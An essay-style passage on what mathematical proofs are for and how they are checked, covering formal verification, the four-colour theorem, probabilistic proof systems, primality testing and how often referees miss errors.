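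Rav thought that replacing proofs with an oracle that only told mathematicians whether a theorem was true would be a disaster. On his account, mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and the proofs then carry those methods to other problems. Theorems are mainly labels for finding one's way around this knowledge. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, adds that this explains why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. A second proof may remove an unnecessary assumption or connect two fields, which the oracle's "yes" could not do.

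The thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that proofs only certify truth. It is less effective against formal proof, because a proof assistant is not an oracle. Lean's kernel can only check a proof that somebody has already found, and can't determine whether a bare conjecture is true.

One could even use the oracle to obtain formal proofs. One could ask it whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million symbols that starts with one of the first 50 symbols in an alphabet of 100, then keep halving the set of possible symbols. About seven questions would fix each symbol, so about seven million would recover the whole proof. Rav would still say something was missing, since he held that formalization cuts the link between the symbols and what they are about. He feared losing human work with ideas, and a finished formal text might or might not help with that.

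*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* distinguishes Rav's question from the narrower one in its title. Someone can agree with Rav about everything proofs are good for and still think a formal proof is the best reason to believe a theorem.

### Weatherall and Wolfson against formal correctness

Weatherall and Wolfson, a philosopher and a mathematician, use these ideas to argue against the Standard View. They call a proof formally correct if it can be translated into a formal system. They say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do, which includes more than justifying the theorem. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

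People who hold this view give two reasons why correctness isn't sufficient. A correct proof may establish a result that nobody learns anything from, perhaps because it concerns structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics. A correct proof of an interesting theorem may also fail to show why the theorem is true. They think a proof that no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing.

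As Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge, defenders of the Standard View can accept most of this, because they never said that correctness was the only virtue of a proof. But the claim about proofs that nobody understands goes too far. Weatherall and Wolfson allow that merely knowing a theorem is true can be valuable when other proofs depend on it. Mathematicians have written many papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of the hypothesis would turn their conclusions into theorems whether or not anybody understood the proof.

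The claim that correctness isn't necessary is bolder. The obvious defense would be a proof that everyone accepts and nobody can formalize, but Weatherall and Wolfson doubt that one could be produced. If such a proof appeared, they expect that logicians would get excited and invent a new system to fit it. They defend the claim in three other ways.

One argument is that no particular formal system can be the standard. Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's results imply that such a proof must use a principle that can't be derived from those axioms, and Gentzen used a strong form of induction. Anyone who accepted only proofs from the axioms of arithmetic would have had to reject his. When L. E. J. Brouwer and his followers proposed to allow only proofs that construct the objects they concern, most mathematicians refused, because they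 would have lost too much good mathematics. This is a sound argument against insisting on a single system, but Avigad and most people who use proof assistants don't insist on one.

People who hold this view also argue from how mathematicians settle disputes. When experts disagree about a new proof, they look for counterexamples, test the result against known cases and try to connect it with things they understand. They almost never formalize the proof to settle the matter. That was a fair description of the past, when formalizing a hard proof took years, although Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture was an exception even then. There will probably be more exceptions as formalization takes less work.

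The third and most original argument is that incorrect proofs can be extremely valuable. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published *Analysis Situs*, which founded algebraic topology but had so many errors that he wrote five supplements. At one point he claimed that any three-dimensional space that an algebraic test called homology cannot distinguish from a sphere must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample and asked the same question with a stronger test, which became the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of it has earned four Fields Medals and a million-dollar prize, though Grigori Perelman declined both his medal and the prize. Weatherall and Wolfson also cite Solomon Lefschetz, who people said never stated a false theorem or gave a correct proof, and Lev Pontryagin, whose wrong calculation of a homotopy group in 1938 led to one of the main tools of algebraic topology.

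Jaffe and Quinn used *Analysis Situs* to make the opposite point. They noted that 15 or 20 years passed before the field really began to develop, and they blamed Poincaré for having "claimed too much, proved too little". Both readings fit the facts, since the paper could have inspired people and also left a mess that slowed them down. But Poincaré's mistake became valuable after he discovered it. If everyone had kept believing the false statement, there would have been no conjecture. Errors like this are fruitful for people who can recognize them, which requires a standard of correctness.

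Weatherall and Wolfson accept part of this. They agree that a wrong proof cannot justify a theorem by itself, and that justification eventually needs correct arguments, meaning ones that mathematicians would still accept after unlimited scrutiny. But they place the value of proof in the whole activity of making, testing and repairing arguments. On this account, a proof written by AI has value only if it gets human mathematicians thinking, and the text alone is "essentially sterile".

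### Justified by a flawed proof, convinced by an unread one

In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof to competent people who have checked it, whether or not it is one. She holds that a simil-proof can justify belief in a theorem even if someone later finds it fallacious.

Suppose that in 1885 a careful reader went through the proof of the four-colour theorem by Kempe, a competent mathematician, and found nothing wrong. The reader's belief in the theorem was arguably reasonable, and it was also true, as Appel and Haken showed in 1976. Yet few people would say that the reader knew the theorem, since the argument was flawed and the reader was lucky that the conclusion held. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief is not always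 knowledge.

So De Toffoli's claim is plausible as a claim about justification, and it fits how mathematicians behave, since they have to rely on published proofs before anyone can be certain of them. It explains why Kempe's readers weren't at fault for accepting his argument, though it doesn't make that argument a proof.

In *Formalizability and Knowledge Ascriptions in Mathematical Practice*, Wilhelmus reports a 2006 online survey about when mathematicians say that someone knows a theorem. It received 76 valid responses from people who taught or did research in mathematics. The answers suggested that they don't necessarily ask whether a person has a formalizable proof before saying that the person knows the theorem. This evidence is weak because the respondents were volunteers from internet newsgroups. Wilhelmus also passes on a simpler argument from Benedikt Löwe and Thomas Müller that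 if knowing a theorem required having a formal proof of it in mind, mathematicians would know almost nothing.

With machine checking, people can believe a sound argument they haven't read, which is the reverse of Kempe's case. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, discusses this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He was reacting to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 articles with new mathematical results, many of them accompanied by Lean files. Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but says this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not "know", in his sense of the word, that the results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

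His reason draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who accepts no step without being compelled to. Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes the skeptic's part, but that a person who plays the part gets something more from it. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Most people who try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points fail, and in failing they come to see why two is the limit. A certificate that two is the limit would not have shown them why.

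This is a good description of what a reader gains, but it is a very strict test of knowledge, because mathematicians cite theorems all the time without having read the proofs. Thurston remembered being suspicious of this habit as a graduate student, then finding that people would give him an explanation when he asked. If trusting Lean is an appeal to authority, so is most citation. An expert can answer questions about why a proof works, while anyone can rerun a kernel, or run a different one, and get a result that doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

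### The case for formal proofs as part of mathematical life

Defenders of formal proof can accept the value of understanding and answer that people study formal proofs too. They can delete an assumption and see which steps fail, or check exactly which earlier results a theorem uses. When a team formalized a theorem of Clausen and Scholze in Lean, in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, its leader Johan Commelin found that he could replace an abstract ingredient of the proof with a simpler, explicit one. Scholze said the project had taught him what made his own proof work. Rav's worry that formalizing breaks the link with meaning does not fit this case, because having to spell out the mathematics helped people understand it better. But the case was favourable, with an expert team working closely with an author. When an AI writes half a million lines overnight, neither the AI nor the people who receive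 the result go through the same experience.

Shared libraries have their own social process. Contributors to Mathlib review one another's definitions and proofs, argue about the right level of generality, and rewrite old material so that others can use it. De Millo and colleagues thought that theorems come to be believed through these activities. Thurston warned that formalizing mathematics on a large scale would require people to make thousands of small, mutually compatible choices about definitions, and he joked about international standards commissions. Mathlib's reviewers do roughly the job of such a commission. They look hardest at definitions and statements, which the kernel cannot check for suitability.

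The remaining reply is that acceptance without correctness is no standard at all. If acceptance made a proof good, Kempe's proof was good until 1890 and became bad when Heawood published its flaw. People generally say instead that it was wrong all along, so they must be using some standard other than acceptance at the time. Weatherall and Wolfson avoid this problem by appealing to what mathematicians would accept in the end. They know of no central, widely credited result whose error took more than a century of active research to find. But someone who needs to rely on a theorem this year can't wait that long. Weatherall and Wolfson also admit that if interest in a subject fades, nobody may ever find its errors.

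This reply counts against defining a correct proof as one that mathematicians accept. It doesn't affect Thurston or Rav, who were writing about what proofs are for. The Standard View better explains what Kempe's readers got wrong, but how Heawood came to notice the error is better explained by De Millo and colleagues.

### The predictions of 1979

De Millo and colleagues made several testable predictions, including that fully automated verifying systems were "out of the question". They relied partly on Albert Meyer's result that a computer able to decide every statement of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. The result still stands, but it concerns the hardest statements of that length. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) frames the practical question as how far a search with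 a given budget can get. AI systems now find formal proofs of major theorems, and kernels check them without anyone's help, so that prediction was wrong.

They also imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and hopes for a 20,000-line proof, and they predicted that for real software the message would never read "VERIFIED". In 2009 a team in Australia completed a formal proof that seL4, the core of a working operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000, or 23 lines of proof for each line of program, compared with 67 in the imagined case. But seL4 is unusual. Most commercial software still has no such proof, largely for reasons that the 1979 paper gave: its specifications are long and peculiar, and they keep changing. (The philosopher James Fetzer raised a separate objection in 1988, that no proof can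 guarantee how a physical computer will behave.)

The paper claimed that "no community could develop" around formal proofs. For a long time this looked right. In 1994 the QED Manifesto called for a single verified library of all mathematics, but the project stalled. Since then, however, a community of contributors has built such a library, Mathlib, in the open.

De Millo and colleagues' prediction that nobody would read long verifications has held up best. Even the people who build on a Mathlib theorem seldom read its formal proof. They inferred from this prediction that formal proofs could not affect anyone's confidence. But Friedman believes what Lean has checked, even though he is about as sympathetic a reader as De Millo and colleagues could hope for in 2026.

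## The view that a proof is what can be checked in the time available

In 1979, the year De Millo and colleagues attacked program verification, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had already accepted Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, even though nobody could read it in full. According to Hales, the proof took about 1,200 hours on an IBM computer. Tymoczko asked whether an argument too long for anyone to check in a lifetime was still a proof in the old sense. By then, computer scientists were using a definition of proof that limits the work of checking.

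### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken followed the plan of Kempe's failed attempt of 1879. Kempe assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Euler's formula guarantees that such a map has a region with at most five neighbours, so Kempe had only a few local arrangements to check. For each one, he tried to show that he could remove the region, colour the smaller map with four colours, and swap colours until one was free for the missing region. If this worked for every arrangement, the smallest five-colour map could not exist. His argument failed for regions with five neighbours. Appel and Haken therefore replaced his short list with a long list of larger arrangements, called configurations. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), they reduced the list to 1,936 and then to 1,482, and a computer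 checked each one.

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct Tymoczko's argument. He held that proofs are traditionally convincing, surveyable and formalizable. The proof of the four-colour theorem was convincing, and he thought it could be formalized, but nobody could survey it. People instead relied on confidence in a machine, which he wrote rests on "the assessment of a complex set of empirical factors". He concluded that the theorem was the first that people knew partly from experience, and that the concept of proof had changed.

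Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. He argued that a good mathematician's difficult proof doesn't become a proof in some new sense because a reader can't follow it, and that the same goes for a computer's proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the empirical element but denied that it was new, since people have always relied on calculations, whether done by a person or a machine. Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori (independent of experience), however people arrive at them. He also proposed a category between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but pointed out that a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

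The history of the proof supports Detlefsen and Luker. Besides the computer's work, someone had to go through about ten thousand cases by hand. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this, and that nobody seemed bothered about errors there. Yet the hand analysis contained several small errors. Appel recalled that at one early talk, the people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while the younger ones had the same trouble with 700 pages of hand calculation.

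Tymoczko also used "survey" in more than one sense. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler between local surveyability, the ability to check every step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A mathematician could understand why a complete list of reducible configurations would prove the four-colour theorem and still be unable to check the list. Appel thought this understanding was enough, because anyone with doubts could write their own program and compare the results.

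### Gonthier's formal proof

In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues found a simpler proof of the four color theorem, with 633 configurations, and most remaining doubts disappeared. But it still combined a text that people could check with computer code that they could not. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier objects that running the same code again is weak evidence, because the most common cause of computer error is a programmer's mistake, which will recur on every run.

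In 2000 he and his collaborators proved formally that part of the code met its specification. They then had to ask whether the specification was right, and decided that the only way to find out was to formalize the whole theorem. They finished in 2005, using Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

A formal proof that spelled out every case would have been enormous, because 137 of the 633 configurations have about 20 million cases each. Gonthier instead wrote a checking program inside Coq and proved that any configuration it accepts is reducible. Coq then only had to run the program. The proof object records the logical steps but not the computation, so it stays a reasonable size.

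Gonthier explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that, to know what the team proved, a reader needs to understand only about 200 lines of definitions. Coq checks the other 60,000 or so. The reader still has to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built it. Tymoczko's empirical element therefore remains, but it is now trust in general-purpose tools that many people have tested on other jobs, whereas Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written for this one theorem.

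Formal proof did not become the norm even for this theorem. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a new proof that also yields a much faster way of colouring maps. No human needs to look at their list of more than 8,200 configurations. The program covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods by sorting them into manageable groups, and the whole check takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. They explain that a formal proof would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, and that the computation is much larger than Gonthier's. Gonthier avoided the first difficulty by writing his program in Coq, so the size of the computation is probably the more serious obstacle. They ask readers to check the mathematics, then a detailed outline of the program, then whether the C++ code matches the outline,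 and to leave only the running to a computer. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer.

### Proofs that a checker can confirm quickly

Computer scientists avoid the vagueness of "survey" by counting steps. A class of claims belongs to NP if every true claim in it has a proof that a computer can check in a reasonable time relative to the claim's length. More exactly, there must be a checking program V and a polynomial q (for example, q(n) = n³) such that a claim x of n symbols is true if and only if there is a string w of at most q(n) symbols for which V accepts x and w within q(n) steps. The string w, called a certificate, serves as the proof.

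For example, Euler conjectured in 1769 that a fifth power is never the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 a computer search found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The four numbers on the left are a certificate that 144⁵ (61,917,364,224) is such a sum. Finding them took a mainframe, but anyone with some patience can check them by hand.

The Standard View has no such limit. A kernel's work depends on the length of the proof, which can be vastly longer than the claim, but a formal proof with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is still as good as any other. Under the NP definition, it would not count as a certificate for a short claim unless the polynomial were enormous. The NP definition is also an idealization, since a check that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but would take far too long in practice. It describes how the work grows as claims get longer, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular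 proof is short enough to check.

### True statements with only very long proofs

Some provable statements have no proof of a usable length. Kurt Gödel's method can be adapted to construct such a statement in a consistent formal system S that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The statement, G, amounts to "G has no proof in S with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols or fewer".

1. Suppose G had such a short proof. Then G would be false, and S could also prove that it was false, by going through the short proof and confirming that it is one. S would prove both G and its negation, which is impossible if S is consistent.
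2. So G has no short proof. That is exactly what G asserts, so G is true.
3. S can prove G too, by listing every string of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of G. But any proof of G in S must have more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The argument in steps 1 and 2 takes only a few lines, but it assumes that S is consistent, which S can't prove about itself. Adding that assumption as an axiom gives G a short proof. The length of a proof therefore depends on the system, and a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. But in any system of this kind, no computer can calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If it could, it could also decide whether any statement was provable by trying every string up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing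 showed in 1936 that no computer can do this.

G is an artificial example, but Paulson thinks that most facts people obtain by long calculation, such as the value of the millionth digit of π, have no short proof either. Few of these facts matter, but there are exceptions, and the most famous is the answer to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. Ronald Graham had asked whether one can colour all the positive whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that one can do this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

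The proofs of the two halves differ enormously in size. For the possible case, a list of 7,824 colours is a complete proof, and a laptop can check it at once. The proof of the impossible case came from a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a logical formula true or proves that there isn't one. It filled 200 terabytes, which a person reading 25 characters a second would need about 250,000 years to read. A computer can regenerate the whole proof from a published 68-gigabyte certificate, which would itself take about 86 years to read at that speed.

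Paulson considers this a mathematical proof "without doubt", though people can survey only tiny parts of it. Even if they choose which parts to check, they would almost certainly miss a single bad step. Clement Lam's calculation that ruled out a projective plane of order 10, which he refused to call a proof, now has a similar status, because other researchers have confirmed it with a SAT solver. If a proof must be short enough for a person to check, neither of these results has one. But a computer can check their formal proofs in the time available to it, so anyone who adopts time as the standard has to specify whether a person or a computer does the checking.

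### Asking questions

A checker can sometimes do better by asking questions than by reading. Goldreich (2025), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, describes traditional proof systems as having a fixed, deterministic checking procedure, and says computer scientists gain a lot by allowing random choices. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, which the verifier has no reason to trust.

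The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If they are isomorphic, the relabelling is a short proof that they are. If they aren't, the obvious proof shows that each possible relabelling fails, one by one, and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings.

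Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours. The prover says they are not isomorphic, and the verifier tests this as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs. Say it picks the triangles, with lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels at random. If 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 become 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, the lines become 4–1, 1–6, 6–4, 2–5, 5–3 and 3–2. The verifier sends this list to the prover.
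3. The prover has to name the original graph. Points 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, so it must have been the pair of triangles.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, as the prover claims, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled list contains no information about the coin, and even an all-powerful prover would be right only half the time. The chance that a prover making a false claim would answer correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

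As *A Proof Checking View of Parameterized Complexity* (2012) recounts, the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include problems like Graham's, where the claim is that no solution exists. A verifier could in principle be convinced of such a claim after reading far less than 200 terabytes, though the prover might need an impossible amount of computation to answer the verifier's questions.

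The verifier ends up with strong evidence but nothing to publish, because someone who later reads a record of the 20 rounds can't know that the coin tosses were secret. The prover and verifier could have agreed on them beforehand.

### Reading a few symbols

A reader who samples steps from an ordinary proof will usually miss a single error. A probabilistically checkable proof is written so that sampling works. According to the PCP theorem, every true claim in NP has such a proof. The verifier uses O(log n) random bits to choose which symbols of the proof to read, where n is the length of the claim. The number of random bits therefore grows only as fast as the number of digits in n, and the number of symbols read stays the same however long the claim is. If the claim is true, a correctly written proof always passes. If it is false, any supposed proof fails at least half the time. Twenty independent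 checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

The rewriting has to spread any error over the whole text, and early constructions did this with polynomials. Suppose part of a proof consists of the numbers 5, 1 and 4. The author turns them into the polynomial 5 + x + 4x² and writes down its values for x = 1, 2, …, 100. Changing any of the three numbers gives a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so at least 98 of the 100 values must change. The full construction also needs tests that the values come from a single polynomial and that the encoded steps follow the rules.

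This method requires a formal proof because the rewriting is a calculation on exact conditions, such as "line 812 follows from lines 40 and 97 by this rule". A phrase like "it is easy to see" in an informal proof doesn't state such a condition. Somebody has to write the complete formal proof, and a computer has to process all of it, before anyone can check it by reading a few symbols. The author therefore does extra work so that the verifier can do less. Most formal mathematics would gain little from this, since a good checker can already check all of Mathlib in about a minute.

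In a 1993 Scientific American article, "The Death of Proof", the science writer John Horgan listed probabilistically checkable proofs among the signs that deduction was dying out. Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, complains that Horgan lumped them together with separate trends, including numerical simulations and computer-generated proofs. Probabilistically checkable proofs are an odd example for Horgan's argument, since each one starts from a complete deduction. Randomized tests for prime numbers would be a better example, because a number can pass without anyone having deduced that it is prime.

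### Testing whether a number is prime

The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, can show that a number is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. To test an odd number n, one first writes n − 1 as a power of 2 times an odd number. For n = 25, this gives 24 = 2³ × 3. One then picks a positive number a below n and, in this example, finds the remainders of a³, a⁶ and a¹² after division by 25. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n must be composite, and a is called a witness.

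For a = 2 the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so 2 is a witness and 25 is composite. For a = 7 they are 18, 24 and 1. The 24 means 7 is not a witness, so someone who tried only 7 would wrongly conclude that 25 is prime. The numbers that give this false result for 25 are 1, 7, 18 and 24.

Rabin proved that for every odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes k rounds of random choices with a probability of at most 1/4ᵏ. For 50 rounds, that bound is about 8 in 10³¹. The test can err only by passing a composite number, because a prime always passes and a witness is a deductive proof that the number is composite.

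This is the chance that a composite number passes. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, uses Bayes' theorem to get from this to the chance that a number that has passed is composite. He multiplies by the odds, before the test, that the number is composite. About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime, so for a random number of that size the chance of error after 50 rounds is at most about 5 in 10²⁸. He also contrasts the test with a lottery, where someone with one ticket in a million can be almost sure of losing, but would be just as sure if the ticket were the winner. A Miller–Rabin result, however, depends on whether the number is prime.

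### Fallis and Easwaran

Mathematicians nevertheless don't accept such a test as a proof that a number is prime. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) and several related papers, Fallis went through their possible reasons in turn and argued that none is a good epistemic reason, meaning one connected with finding out what is true.

Certainty can't be the reason mathematicians accept deductive proofs but not randomized tests, because long deductive proofs don't provide it. Fallis's example was the classification of finite simple groups, which then ran to about 10,000 pages in hundreds of publications and which no single person had followed completely. It almost certainly contained invalid steps, while a primality test can easily have an error rate below one in a billion. Mathematicians also publish proofs with deliberate gaps, so they don't always insist on a complete deduction, which would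 be certain if nobody had made a mistake, whereas a randomized test can go wrong through bad luck alone. Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem in 1931, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first full one in 1939. The test's reliance on physical equipment isn't a good objection either, since long calculations rely on paper or computers too. Fallis grants that a deductive proof may explain more, but journals publish unilluminating proofs if they are the first for an interesting result.

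Easwaran accepts all of this for the sake of argument and proposes a property that Fallis had overlooked. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps on the page, without trusting the author. Deductive proofs are transferable even when they skip steps, as long as experts can fill them in. A list of 50 successful Miller–Rabin rounds isn't transferable, because the reader doesn't know how the author chose the numbers. An author who wanted people to believe that 25 is prime could truthfully report that 1, 7, 18 and 24 all pass. A large composite number may have many such misleading choices.

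Fixing the choices in advance, for instance by taking them from the digits of π, does not help either. In some arguments the author needs only one prime from a large set, and could search the set for a composite number that passes the test with those digits. Readers can run the test with their own random numbers, but Easwaran replies that they then have a new piece of evidence and not the author's proof.

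Transferability explains the practice well. It also fits the status of computer proofs, which Easwaran considers borderline because readers can inspect the program and any part of its reasoning but can't go through it all. But a test's lack of transferability gives little reason to doubt that a particular number is prime, since anyone can rerun the test on a laptop, and after that it doesn't matter whether the author cheated. Easwaran says that transferability benefits the community, not the individual, by keeping arguments in public view so that later readers can find mistakes if standards of rigour change. He leaves open whether this is worth giving up the extra knowledge that reproducible but non-transferable evidence would bring.

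In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro discusses a problem for the proposal. Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell have observed that some acceptable proofs contain nontrivial mistakes that other experts can fix. An expert who notices such a mistake will not be convinced by the written proof alone and has to rely on being able to repair it. Requiring transferability therefore seems to exclude some proofs that mathematicians accept.

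Mathematicians no longer have to choose between a proof that a number is prime and an efficient test. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test that uses no random choices. People still use the probabilistic Miller–Rabin test because it is faster.

### A reader with a deadline

The same use of Bayes' theorem applies to a person who reads a proof against a deadline. Let p be the probability that the proof is correct before anyone reads it, and let d be the chance that the reader finds an error in the time allowed, if there is one. Assume that the reader never reports an error in a correct proof. A clean report can then come about in two ways. Either the proof is correct, with probability p, or it is wrong and the reader missed the error, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). After a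 clean report, the probability that the proof is correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If d = 0.8 and a competent reader finds no error, a proof that had an even chance of being correct now has an 83% chance. One that started at 5%, such as a stranger's two-page proof of a famous conjecture, rises only to 21%, so it is still probably wrong. Results for some other values follow.

| Chance of being correct beforehand | Clean report, d = 0.5 | Clean report, d = 0.8 | Clean report, d = 0.99 |
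|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 84% |

If a reader has probability d of catching an error in a flawed proof, a clean report multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 1/(1 − d), which is 5 when d = 0.8. Passing fifty rounds of Miller–Rabin multiplies the odds that a number is prime by at least 10³⁰, so prior belief hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal with a human reader. Rabin's bound is also a theorem that holds for every composite number, whereas a reader's d is an estimate, and a confident style or a famous author may lower d.

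A deadline limits how many pages a referee can check, which lowers d, the chance of finding an error if there is one. Suppose a referee has ten hours for a fifty-page paper, needs an hour to check a page properly, and notices nine out of ten errors on the ten pages checked. If errors are equally likely on every page, d is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a clean report raises the chance that the proof is correct only from 50% to 55%. Referees do better by going straight to the difficult places. If the ten pages they check contain 70% of the errors, d rises to 0.63, and a clean report raises that chance to 73%.

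The p in the formula is slightly odd, because whether a formal proof is valid is a matter of logic, and standard probability theory assumes that a rational person is already certain of every logical truth. Easwaran points out that such a person would know every theorem and have no need of mathematics. In practice, p describes the beliefs of someone who hasn't had time to finish the reasoning. To allow for such beliefs, the philosopher Haim Gaifman suggests giving probabilities only to some statements, perhaps those short enough for the person to grasp, and requiring consistency only for deductions that use only those statements. Easwaran doubts that this is enough, since a very long proof can consist entirely of short statements.

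More readers help if their errors are independent. With d = 0.8, two clean reports multiply the odds by 25, which raises a proof's chance of being correct from 5% to 57%, and a third raises it to 87%. But real readers share training and assumptions, so their errors are often not independent. If a wrong proof has a one-in-ten chance of containing only errors that everyone in the field would overlook, clean reports from that field can multiply the odds by at most 10, however many there are, and a proof that starts at 5% never gets past 35%. The seminars that studied Voevodsky's false lemma were probably in this position.

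## How often human checking fails

When a referee reports no errors in a proof, the value of that report depends on how likely the referee was to catch one. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this in mathematics. The evidence is mostly interviews with editors, one small count of errors in published papers, and the histories of a few famous proofs that people later rechecked.

### Errors, gaps and false theorems

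Some mistakes in a mathematical text matter much more than others. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n. A proof that stops at n² + n = n(n + 1) has a gap, because the reader still has to notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A proof that relies on n² and n both being even contains an error, since neither is even when n = 3, but the theorem is still true and can be proved by the factorisation. By contrast, a proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime can't be repaired, because the 'theorem' is false. It holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41².

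Even people who count mistakes can confuse incorrect theorems with incorrect proofs. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Lamport (2019) apologized for doing so. He had said in several talks that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems, but his evidence was that a third contain incorrect theorems or incorrect proofs.

### What referees find and what they miss

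The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed said referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. Far more often, a referee gets stuck at some step and reports a gap without knowing how serious it is. The author can usually fill it by writing more carefully. Sometimes the changes open a new gap elsewhere, and sometimes the author gives up and withdraws the paper. Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One editor could not get anybody to comment on a paper. Someone at a party later explained that people in the field doubted the result but hadn't yet found the mistake.

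Referees vary widely in how closely they check proofs. One told Greiffenhagen about simply believing the second part of a 34-page paper because the first part was so good. Referees also tend to read established authors less closely than new ones, which saves time but helps to explain how errors like Voevodsky's survive. When Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) surveyed 13 editors, only about half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. Some of Greiffenhagen's editors thought that lower-ranked journals hardly referee at all, while another thought that they sometimes referee better because they ask people who have more time. Nobody has tested these impressions, for example by planting errors in submitted papers.

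Most errors that surface after publication do so because somebody tries to use the result. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville gives an example from his own work. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced that some gaps between neighbouring primes are smaller than any fixed fraction of the average gap. They had only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas, but these resembled known results and experts believed them. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then pushed the method further and deduced that infinitely many gaps are at most 16. This was suspiciously close to the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many gaps are exactly 2. They traced their steps back to one of the lemmas and found a counterexample. Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct argument with János Pintz, and work building on it has shown that infinitely many gaps are at most 246.

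Authors also catch their own errors. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one of the top journals, then read the printer's proofs and found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The mistake invalidated the argument, but the result was correct, and someone else proved it two years later.

### How many published papers are wrong

Maurice Lecat listed about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians in 1935, and a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* once said, half joking, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Neither gives a reliable error rate, since Lecat didn't say how many correct papers he had passed over and the editor was guessing. In 2013 Joseph Grcar counted published corrections instead. According to Fukui, he found that mathematics has very few published corrections but is not notably freer of error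 than other fields. Grcar thought that people seldom report errors, though a low correction rate could also mean that there are few to report.

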